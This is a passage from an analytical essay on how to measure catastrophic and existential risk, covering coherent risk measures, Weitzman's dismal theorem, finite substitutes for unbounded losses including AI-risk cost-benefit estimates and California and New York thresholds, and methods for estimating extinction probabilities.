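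- Monotonicity: if X is never greater than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0, so doubling every possible loss doubles the risk.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c, so adding a certain loss of c raises the risk by c.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two risks never makes them worse than they are separately. Otherwise, a company could appear to reduce its risk just by splitting in two.

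A risk measure that satisfies all four axioms is called coherent. Expected loss is coherent as long as it is finite. The axioms come from finance, and positive homogeneity is questionable even there, because a very large investment may be hard to sell in a crisis. Positive homogeneity also conflicts with Parfit's comparison if X counts only deaths, since it makes eight billion certain deaths exactly twice as bad as four billion.

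The original papers considered only a finite number of possible outcomes, so every loss had a maximum. Delbaen extended the theory to bounded losses in general, but also proved that on an atomless probability space, no coherent risk measure gives a finite number to every random loss. A space is atomless if any event with a positive probability can be split into less probable ones, as when a loss depends on a continuous quantity such as wind speed.

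The form these measures take on bounded losses helps explain the theorem. Cherny's *Pricing with Coherent Risk* describes the standard result that, under a mild continuity condition, the risk of a bounded loss is its highest average across a set of probability distributions. In an atomless space, for any distribution in the set, we can construct a loss whose average under it is infinite. Capped versions of that loss have finite averages, but these averages, and therefore the risks, grow without limit as the cap rises. By monotonicity, the uncapped loss is at least as risky as every capped version, so its risk cannot be finite.

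One response is to exclude losses with no finite average. *Model Spaces for Risk Measures* (2017) notes that the set of all random variables is generally too large for measures that rely on some kind of average, and lists smaller sets that analysts use, such as the set of losses with a finite mean. This restriction is reasonable for most of finance, but it excludes the losses this section considers.

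Another response is to let the risk measure take infinite values. Cherny does this, though he remarks that in practice everything is bounded by the number of atoms in the universe. He thought it "hopeless" to derive such measures from axioms. Lepinette and Vu (2024), in *Coherent Risk Measure on L^0*, use a later construction that does derive them from axioms, starting from the set of financial positions that count as acceptable. The measure still satisfies the four axioms, but like expected loss, it cannot rank policies whose risk is infinite.

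### Quantiles and pooling

Quantiles exist for every loss distribution, however heavy its tail. The best-known quantile in risk management is value at risk, the level that losses stay below with a chosen probability. In the example with an exponent of 0.8, the 99% value at risk is about 316,000 deaths, and it is almost the same whether losses are capped at 8 billion, capped at 10¹⁶ or uncapped.

The 99% value at risk is stable because it ignores how bad the worst 1% of cases are. If an activity has a 0.5% chance of causing human extinction and otherwise harms nobody, its 99% value at risk is zero. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, corrects this and is coherent for losses with a finite mean, but it depends on the cap. For the worst 1% of disasters in the earlier example, expected shortfall is about 8.3 million deaths with a cap of 8 billion and about 158 million lives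 with a cap of 10¹⁶.

Value at risk can also violate subadditivity, for example when losses have an infinite mean. Suppose two insurers each cover one of two independent risks with the same Pareto distribution, and they consider sharing, with each paying half of both losses. Sharing normally makes a very large bill less likely. Half of one loss exceeds a high threshold by itself only if the full loss is more than twice the threshold. With an exponent of 2, a loss twice as large is only a quarter as likely, and since there are two losses, each insurer's chance of a bill above the threshold falls by half. With an exponent of 0.8, a loss twice as large is still 57% as likely, so sharing two losses raises that chance by about 15%. If ten insurers shared ten such risks equally, each would be about 58% more likely to face a bill above a very high threshold.

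*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) shows that spreading a position over several independent Pareto losses with an exponent of 1 or less raises the chance of exceeding any given threshold above the minimum loss, not only extreme ones. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore hold one whole loss rather than a share of several. Spreading cannot raise the chance at every threshold if the mean is finite, but Chen and colleagues find a similar penalty for capped losses if the cap is high enough. In their market model, holders of infinite-mean Pareto losses do not share them with each other, though they may gain by passing them to outsiders who can tolerate more risk.

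### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An expected loss can be infinite even if there is a limit on how much a society can lose. A society cannot lose more than everything it consumes, but the value of a little extra consumption may grow without limit as the society approaches destitution. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) used this to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail for climate change. Weitzman's result became known as the dismal theorem.

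His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 in the present and an uncertain amount, C, in the future, after subtracting climate damage. Economists often assume "constant relative risk aversion", which means that people's willingness to risk a given percentage of their wealth doesn't depend on how wealthy they are. If the degree of risk aversion is 2, a typical value, the utility of consumption is −1/C, plus a constant that makes no difference. Utility falls without limit as C approaches zero. The value of a small extra amount of consumption is 1/C², so it is 10,000 times as high at 1% of today's consumption as it is today.

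If the logarithm of future consumption C follows a normal distribution with a known spread, extremely low consumption is so improbable that the average of 1/C² is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited observations. Weitzman starts from a prior that favours no particular scale, then averages over all possible spreads. This replaces the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much fatter tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but never as thin as the normal distribution's, because very few observations come from the extremes.

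The tails are then too fat for the utility function to give a finite average. Suppose the probability density is inversely proportional to the tenth power of the logarithm of consumption. A world in which consumption is 10²¹ times lower than today is then only about 39% less likely than one in which it is 10²⁰ times lower, but an extra unit of consumption there is worth 100 times as much. The value keeps rising faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite. This infinity comes from combining the Student-t distribution with this utility function, and the distribution's own mean need not be infinite.

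The amount of present consumption that a person would give up for one extra guaranteed unit in the future is this average multiplied by a discount factor. Because the average is infinite, the amount is also infinite at any positive discount factor, however small.

Weitzman did not leave the answer at infinity. No society could survive on 10⁻²⁰ of today's consumption, so he set a lowest level, D, below which people die. He linked D to the "value of a statistical life", the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. If λ is that value divided by annual consumption and risk aversion is 2, then

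D = 1/(1 + λ)

A rough estimate for an individual is λ = 100, which puts D at about 1% of today's consumption and caps the value of an extra unit at about 10,000. If λ is 1,000, the cap is about a million. Strictly, the dismal theorem states that the average value of an extra future unit grows without limit as λ does. For the end of civilization, λ should presumably be much higher than for one person's death, but nobody knows how much higher.

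Weitzman acknowledged that infinity can easily be replaced with a large finite number, but he objected that the number then depends on a cap that we do not understand. He argued that the only legitimate way around this is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage, which he thought was lacking for climate change. He roughly estimated that if greenhouse gas concentrations doubled, there would be a 5% chance of at least 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of at least 20°C, though he called these figures "wildly uncertain".

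*Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) describes how the economist Simon Dietz capped losses at 99% of consumption. With this cap, and with greenhouse gases stabilized at 550 parts per million, the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $378 or $224, depending on the discount rate and the degree of risk aversion. The American government had obtained about $43 from the same model, with a higher discount rate. In the $378 case, the 5th and 95th percentiles were $27 and $1,741. Catastrophic outcomes clearly affected the average, but so did discounting, which would have made no difference if the average had been infinite.

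### Replies to the theorem

According to *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013), Horowitz and Lange, as well as Karp, accept that the first extra unit of future consumption has infinite value but deny that this justifies unlimited spending. If we could guarantee people in the future at least 5% of today's consumption, a further unit would be worth at most 400 times as much as one today, so at some point we should stop saving. Nordhaus similarly objected that Weitzman's analysis includes no choice of policy, and doubted that the theorem has special consequences for policy.

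Millner replies that the guarantee is unrealistic, because even strict climate policies leave some chance of disaster. He therefore considers policies that change only the probabilities. Suppose that at high temperatures the probability density falls in proportion to Tᵍ and consumption falls in proportion to Tᵞ. If η is the degree of risk aversion, expected welfare is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

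A simple model of climate feedbacks gives g = 2, and Nordhaus's economic model uses γ = 2. With these values, expected welfare is finite only if risk aversion is below 1.5, but Nordhaus sets it at 2. With Weitzman's estimate of about 6.7 for γ, the limit falls to 1.15. If no policy makes the tail thin enough, the theorem applies to the whole decision, not just the first unit.

Other critics reject the fat tail. Weitzman's prior is only one way to represent ignorance, and Millner points out that a common alternative, the principle of maximum entropy, would give a thin tail. A physical argument is that a climate that is more sensitive to greenhouse gases takes longer to warm fully. In a simple model, the warming by any given date therefore has an upper limit, even if the eventual warming does not.

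Millner finds the physical argument plausible for temperature but not for consumption. In standard economic models, people still have something to consume at any finite temperature, even one at which blood would boil. If consumption falls to zero at a temperature the world might reach, expected welfare is infinitely low whenever risk aversion is at least 1, even without a fat tail.

The utility function is easier to challenge. As Millner recounts, the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for any unbounded utility function, some gamble has infinite expected utility. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus* that the dismal theorem combines a utility function with an incompatible probability distribution. They keep the heavy tail but use utility functions for which the value of extra consumption stays finite as consumption approaches zero. In their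 version of Nordhaus's model, the best policies are finite and change little when the inputs change slightly. Greater uncertainty leads to more investment but less spending on cutting emissions, which is not the response Weitzman had in mind.

Ikefuji and colleagues also consider it obvious that the price of reducing a catastrophic risk is finite, since no society would give up all its wealth to stop an asteroid or a burst dike. Nordhaus used asteroids to make a similar point. However, low spending on asteroid defence is weak evidence of what a society should be willing to pay. Millner constructs a population in which everyone's utility is bounded, but total welfare still falls without limit because there is no upper limit on how risk-averse a few people can be. A survey could easily miss those people. The example depends on giving full weight to arbitrarily extreme preferences, which Millner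 accepts is open to dispute.

Millner nevertheless agrees that changing the utility function mathematically removes the theorem's infinite result. He adds a parameter, ν, that makes utility finite at zero consumption. With a very fat-tailed distribution, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 cuts the value of an extra unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, while raising it further makes little difference. He considers values above 1 reasonable and argues that Weitzman was wrong to expect every finite answer to be arbitrarily large. But choosing ν, like choosing any other limit on utility, is an ethical judgement, here about how bad it would be for people to have nothing.

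The theorem is also less relevant to human extinction than it first appears. Weitzman's welfare function doesn't include population size, and Millner calls it "manifestly absurd" to let consumption fall to zero without considering that the population would fall too. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which defines welfare as population size times the amount by which average utility exceeds a fixed level. Under both this view and classical utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's utility, a world with no people has zero welfare. So if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the infinitely bad outcome is people surviving in ever deeper poverty, and extinction would be better.

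## Finite substitutes for an unbounded loss

Governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes before anyone has settled what the distant future is worth. They can use a finite substitute, a bounded quantity that an analyst assesses in place of an unbounded loss. The analyst might count only people now alive, stop counting at a chosen date, or ask only whether a disaster would kill more than a certain number of people. Each of these limits makes the standard formula usable but can also change which action looks best.

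### Counting only people now alive

If the chance of human extinction is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is 0.1% of eight billion people, or 8 million deaths a year. An analyst can calculate this without predicting space settlement or the hazard a million years from now, and a health ministry could compare the result with deaths from malaria. But because this measure counts only people alive now, it makes extinction only about 1% worse than Parfit's war that kills 99% of people.

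In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue on this basis that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

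They consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply 0.1 points by 5/9, the share of people killed | Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points |
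| Multiply by 330 million Americans | 181,500 lives saved on average |
| Multiply by $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Discount at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Keep only the 80% that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion |

These inputs are deliberately cautious. Seven million dollars is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a statistical life. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

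The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment explains what a reduction of 0.1 points means but gives little reason to believe the package would achieve it. With their other cautious inputs, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can draw on the actual losses from COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

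Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, also begins with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual U.S. GDP per person of about $85,000.

In Jones's model, AI either kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period or never does. If δ₀ is the risk without any spending and φ is the share of it that money can remove, the risk after spending a share s of GDP each year is

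δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e⁻ᵃˢ

where a measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with other inputs, the average was 8.1%, although the best amount was zero in a third of them. Jones then adds one future generation the size of today's population, which raises the baseline answer to 29.5%.

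These percentages look too high for the inputs. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The March 2025 draft seems to reach its answer by counting the benefit of ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one of them. If the cost covers all ten years, optimal spending with the same inputs is zero when only living people count, and about 5% of GDP a year when the future generation counts too.

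Prevention may still be a good investment, because the result depends heavily on how much risk each dollar removes. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. In Jones's baseline case, spending that much would reduce the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume. The two estimates cover different spending, since most of the $400 billion would go to preventing pandemics, but neither has much evidence behind it. Leaving out future generations makes the loss easy to calculate, but it doesn't make a policy's benefit any easier to estimate.

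Counting only people now alive also imposes a time limit. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old at $10 million today but at $7.5 million in ten years, when that person will have about 30 years left instead of 40. Hardly anyone alive now will be alive in 2150, so preventing a catastrophe that would kill ten billion people that year would be worth almost nothing by this measure.

### Stopping at a fixed date

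An analyst who thinks future people matter can include them up to a chosen horizon. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (*Risks*, 2025) estimates the benefit of halving all non-natural extinction risk from 2026 to 2125. It gives every generation equal weight but stops after 1.6 million years, because *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.8 million years and our own species has already existed for 0.2 million.

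The study takes its hazard rates from published statements about humanity's prospects. For example, it converts a 50% chance of extinction this century, which it attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees, into a constant hazard of about 0.8% a year. The resulting rates range from about 0.07% to 1.5% a year. In that range, halving the hazard for a century adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival, or 296 to 412 billion years of life if the population stays at 8.4 billion.

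The researchers value each year of life at the world's average GDP per person, but they give two different ranges for the total: $1,315 to $1,831 trillion in one paragraph and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion in the next. Their estimate in years of life is therefore more reliable than their estimate in dollars.

They also tried horizons of 370,000, 50,000 and 10,000 years and were surprised to find that the gain in expected survival hardly changed. The constant hazard explains most of this. If the hazard is r a year, halving it for a century adds

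[1 − (1 − r/2)¹⁰⁰]/r

years on average, which is close to 50 when r is small. This is the cancellation in Thorstad's simple model again, where halving a century's risk is worth half a century. At the hazards in the study's range, humanity has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving for 10,000 years, so it makes almost no difference what an analyst assumes about the period after that.

The horizon matters a great deal if the hazard is much lower. If the hazard is one in a million a year, halving it for a century adds about half a year of expected survival within the next 10,000 years, but about 40 years within the next 1.6 million. Most of this difference disappears under the study's assumption that extinction will happen before the horizon ends, which changes the gains to about 25 and 37 years. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption matters for small hazards. It is also part of the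 reason that discount rates above 0.0001% a year made halving the risk of extinction appear harmful at some hazard levels.

Stopping at a date makes the total finite, but it can still be unmanageably large. The researchers wanted to test ordinary rates of population growth but found that anything above 0.1% a year made the total far too large. Over 1.6 million years, growth of 0.1% a year multiplies a population by about 10⁶⁹⁴. An analyst who allows even slight growth therefore has to justify the end date as carefully as the hazard.

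A discount rate can instead give later years gradually less weight. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a rate of 3% a year. If nobody can stop AI development, they calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even using the low risk estimates of sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If society can still choose, and AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, they find AI worth developing only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The 10% figure is for eliminating the danger entirely, which no available spending can guarantee, so it differs from Jones's optimal budget, which depends on what spending can achieve.

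Fixed horizons are also common in engineering approaches to AI. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors a deployed AI and keeps updating an estimate of its risk. They define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour "over a specified time horizon":

R = ∫ L(ω) p(ω) dω

Here ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the harm it would do and p(ω) is its probability density. Time appears in the sentence but not in the formula, and the definition leaves open whether the horizon is an event window, a consequence window or both. If an AI system caused extinction, L would include the loss of every later generation under a one-year event window, but not under a one-year consequence window. Banerjee and Raju don't need to settle this, because CENTRY cannot measure L, p or R directly. It infers risk from unexpected changes in how the AI interacts with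 its surroundings. This might be a good way to detect a faulty medical system, but it relies on someone else to decide how bad the worst outcomes are.

A fixed end date can also favor policies that only delay a catastrophe. If the horizon is 2100, postponing a catastrophe from 2095 to 2105 looks like a complete success, while preventing one in 2105 looks worthless.

### Replacing extinction with a countable threshold

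Lawmakers in California and New York have chosen a much smaller loss that an investigator could verify after an accident. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident and from certain kinds of conduct, such as giving expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon.

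New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act adopts California's term and its lower threshold of more than 50 people. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended act in March 2026 and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's law has been in force since January 2026.

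Researchers often use "catastrophic risk" to refer to far larger harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk.

| Definition | Term | Human toll |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
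| Original RAISE Act | Critical harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million deaths, for example |
| Shulman and Thornley | Global catastrophe | At least 5 billion deaths |

A low threshold works well for deciding which dangers a developer must plan for and report, since a single incident that could kill everyone could also kill 51 people. It is a poor basis for allocating money, because a safeguard that prevents a hundred incidents that would each kill 60 people would score a hundred times as high as one that prevents human extinction. The single-incident condition also leaves out Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophes and the gradual loss of human control.

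An analyst also cannot infer the chance of extinction from the chance of crossing the threshold. If death tolls above 50 followed a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 0.8, about one such incident in 3.7 million would kill more than eight billion people. With an exponent of 1.2, the proportion would be one in seven billion. Better data on incidents that kill a few hundred people would not show whether the same distribution holds for tolls that large.

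The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, with no minimum toll. The wording is almost identical to that of Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes as the root of many international standards. The act applies the definition to health, safety and fundamental rights, including rights such as privacy that have no obvious unit of loss.

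*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that even the probability of harm is ambiguous until someone chooses what to count. The chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one does so during a year can be far higher, because it builds up across users and over time. If each interaction independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, and there are a billion interactions a year, the annual chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

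For a disaster that can happen repeatedly, an analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the expected number per year, which is one in this example. Extinction cannot happen twice, so the analyst should instead use the 63% probability. A company that reports only the one-in-a-billion figure would describe a single interaction accurately but give a very misleading impression of the overall danger.

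Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking". It matters in practice because the act leaves many assessments to the companies that provide or deploy AI systems. In another of their examples, a company treats probability purely as an observed frequency and collects very little data, so any harm not yet in its records would have a probability of zero. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least expose the choice.

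Gasiola and colleagues also doubt that "combination" in the EU AI Act's definition of risk means multiplication. A very severe harm with a tiny probability can have a low expected loss, yet the act prohibits some practices because of their severity alone. For example, it bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with certain exceptions. They call this a severity-first approach, in which regulators judge how bad a harm would be before they consider its probability. A regulator could place extinction in the highest class without putting a number on the loss. But the classes would not show how large a chance of a lesser disaster is as bad as a small chance of extinction, and someone dividing a budget between preventing the two needs to know that.

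AI developers often rely on a model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, a substitute that is even further from the loss. Touzet and colleagues object that these scores measure neither harm nor its likelihood, and so are only inputs to a risk model. A score on a biology test, for example, does not show how many people would try to misuse the model or how many of them would succeed.

### When a finite substitute gives the right ranking

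If every option affects only the chance of extinction, and over the same period, an analyst can rank the options by counting only people now alive. Each percentage point cut from that chance saves 80 million living people in expectation. Counting future generations as well multiplies the value of every option by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. It can change if options also affect disasters that humanity would survive.

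Suppose that three hypothetical projects cost the same, and that extinction would eliminate Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth.

| Project | Effect | Living people saved on average | Including future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01 points | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| Arms control | Cuts the chance of a war that kills 5 billion, but from which humanity recovers, by 0.1 points | 5 million | 5 million |
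| Refuge | Adds 0.01 points to the chance that 10,000 people survive an otherwise total catastrophe and rebuild | 1 | 1 trillion |

Arms control is the best project if only living people count and the worst if future lives count too. This reversal doesn't require an astronomical number of future lives. AI safety research overtakes arms control once extinction would prevent more than 42 billion future lives, about five times the present population.

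Shulman and Thornley recognize both differences. They consider AI safety and pandemic prevention good investments whether the goal is to save living people or to protect the distant future, because AI and pandemics could kill billions and also account for much of the existential risk. Preventing nuclear war, by contrast, is an efficient way to save living people but a less efficient way to protect the distant future. Ord gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe. A nuclear war could, however, also leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers.

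Even governments that agree on how to rank projects could disagree about how much to spend. A government that counts only living people should stop when the next project costs more than its benefit to them is worth, while one that counts 10¹⁶ future lives should continue far beyond that point. Shulman and Thornley reply that the extra spending would achieve little, because the best projects would already be funded and further ones would partly duplicate them. In their example, safer research and better monitoring would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens, which starts at 1%. The first project would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the second by only 0.25.

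The example shows why returns diminish but not how quickly, since its numbers are invented. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, cutting the risk by even 0.001 percentage points would save 100 billion lives on average. Shulman and Thornley argue more persuasively that a government could not sustain a policy that imposed extreme costs on voters for such small reductions in risk, because voters would not accept it.

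Shulman and Thornley propose to justify spending on refuges by counting what citizens would willingly pay to protect future generations as part of the benefit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges. Future people would then have a finite value in the calculation, but that value would depend on how much people now alive are willing to pay. If citizens became unwilling to pay, the same refuge would lose nearly all of its measured benefit, even though it would protect as many future lives.

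## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

A finite substitute makes the loss countable, but the calculation still needs a probability. Shulman and Thornley took theirs from Ord, and Jones's baseline assumed a 1% risk from AI. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) examines where such numbers come from, using 67 published estimates that cover 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

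### Extrapolation from smaller events

The simplest method is to count how often something has happened and assume it will keep happening at the same rate. This suits asteroids and supervolcanoes, which leave traces in the rock. For a disaster larger than any on record, an analyst can assume the sizes of events follow a particular distribution, fit it to the smaller events, and calculate the chance of an extreme one. Researchers have used power laws, such as the Pareto distribution, to model deaths from biological weapons, and an exponential distribution to model influenza pandemics.

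The choice of distribution can matter far more than the data. Suppose 1 in 100 pandemics kills more than a million people. If the tail is a power law with an exponent of 1, about 1 in 800,000 pandemics would kill more than eight billion. If the distribution is exponential, about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ would. Both distributions match the record at a million deaths, and we can't determine from past pandemics which is right at eight billion.

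Another approach is to break an unprecedented event into steps that have precedents and multiply their probabilities. Two groups did this for influenza experiments that might start a pandemic, using the chances of a laboratory infection and a containment failure. Beard and colleagues report that the two groups' estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both used the same model for the same risk.

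Short records also tend to miss rare events. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of records has a 67% chance of containing no impact, and an analyst who counts only impacts would then estimate the rate as zero. Counting near misses helps, because asteroids pass close to the Earth more often than they hit it. It helps less with nuclear crises, because people disagree about how close each one came to war.

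### Bounds from humanity's survival so far

Nobody can observe how often *Homo sapiens* goes extinct, but if natural hazards were very dangerous, our long survival would be surprising. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that natural hazards cause extinction at a constant rate of μ a year, so the probability of surviving for t years is

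e⁻ᵘᵗ, where u = μ

Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. To find the rate at which we would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, we set the expression equal to 0.1 and solve:

μ = ln(10)/200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

If the natural extinction rate were about 1 in 87,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had a 10% chance of surviving its 200,000 years so far. At about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been only one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that rate almost certainly too high. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year. This is about 1 in 8,700 a century, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks.

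The 10% in this calculation is the probability of surviving given the rate, not the probability that the rate exceeds the bound. The two are equal for someone who starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, but starting with more weight on high rates would give a weaker bound. The method's great advantage is that it needs no list of hazards, so it also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered.

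A serious objection is that observers always find that their own species has survived. If a species needs 200,000 years to become able to date fossils, every species that dates its own fossils will find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous its planet is. Beard and colleagues raise a similar problem for historical records in general, which can't include any event that would have prevented our existence. This effect is known as the anthropic shadow.

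Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection with four models of how a species comes to make scientific observations. In the simplest, a single chance step, such as a mutation that makes language possible, has the same probability of happening every year. They then calculate the probability of a long survival record given that the step happened before extinction. As the step becomes extremely unlikely, this probability approaches

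(1 + μt)e⁻ᵘᵗ

This weakens the 1 in 87,000 bound only to about 1 in 51,000, and the 1 in 14,000 bound to about 1 in 12,000. The effect is small because the few species that become observers on a very dangerous planet do so early. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the step would normally take a million, the species that take the step before going extinct do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they would find a much shorter record of survival than ours.

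The objection succeeds if early observers are impossible. If the step always took exactly 195,000 years, for example, only the last 5,000 years of our record would be evidence about the risk, and a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of extinction would be compatible with it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development seems to vary a great deal. Other species provide a further check, since their survival was not necessary for us to exist. The highest median extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million years for each species, well below the bound, and *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.7 million years.

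The bound is good evidence that natural extinction is unlikely in any one century. But it applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it provides almost no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI. The same formula gives only a weak bound when the record is short. Humanity has survived 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, which gives a bound of ln(10)/81, or about 2.8% a year. A hazard at that level would have about a 94% chance of causing extinction within a century.

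The doomsday argument also uses the age of humanity, but it uses no evidence about hazards. In the astrophysicist Richard Gott's version, we should assume that we live at a random point in human history, so there is a 2.5% chance that we are in its last 2.5%. If we are not, humanity will survive for at least 1/39 as long as it already has, or about 5,100 more years. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction in the next century. Beard and colleagues rate such arguments very low for rigour but say they can serve as a starting point, to be revised in light of evidence. Because there is so little evidence, the final estimate can depend mostly on the starting point.

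### Fault trees and system models

Engineers use a fault tree to work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. An "and" gate means that several things must go wrong together, and an "or" gate means that any one of them is enough. The analyst estimates a probability for each basic cause, and the tree combines these into a probability for the failure. It also shows which safeguards would help most.

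Researchers used a fault tree to estimate the risk of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, report the result as a 90% interval from 0.001% to 7% a year. If the risk is constant, the chance of such a war over a century is between 0.1% and 99.9%. They worry that policymakers will dismiss such a wide range as ignorance, and argue that an upper end of 7% is a reason to pay attention. The range is too wide for an expected loss calculation, but reporting only its midpoint would hide the most useful finding, that nobody has ruled out a very high risk.

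Simple fault trees can give the wrong probability when causes are connected. Suppose four safeguards against an AI catastrophe each have a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is 6.25% if they fail independently, but it could be as high as 50% if a single cause, such as unexpectedly fast progress, would defeat them all. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes a similar criticism of a "Swiss cheese" model of AI risk, in which a catastrophe requires a hole in every layer of protection. It argues that the links between layers make the probability higher than it first appears, and adds that the model's list of possible states and outcomes may be incomplete. Including Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for unknown scenarios would acknowledge that gap, but it wouldn't make the probability of those scenarios easier to estimate.

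Bayesian networks handle connections between events better because each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it. But someone has to fill in all those tables, and when data are scarce the result depends heavily on the modeller's initial guesses. Beard and colleagues found no direct application of these networks to existential risk.

A third option is to adapt an existing large scientific model, such as a climate or pandemic model. This approach can draw on years of work and testing, though scientists rarely build these models to study the end of civilization. Extreme results are outliers, and experts can disagree about whether they reflect a real danger or a failure of the model.

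### Expert judgement

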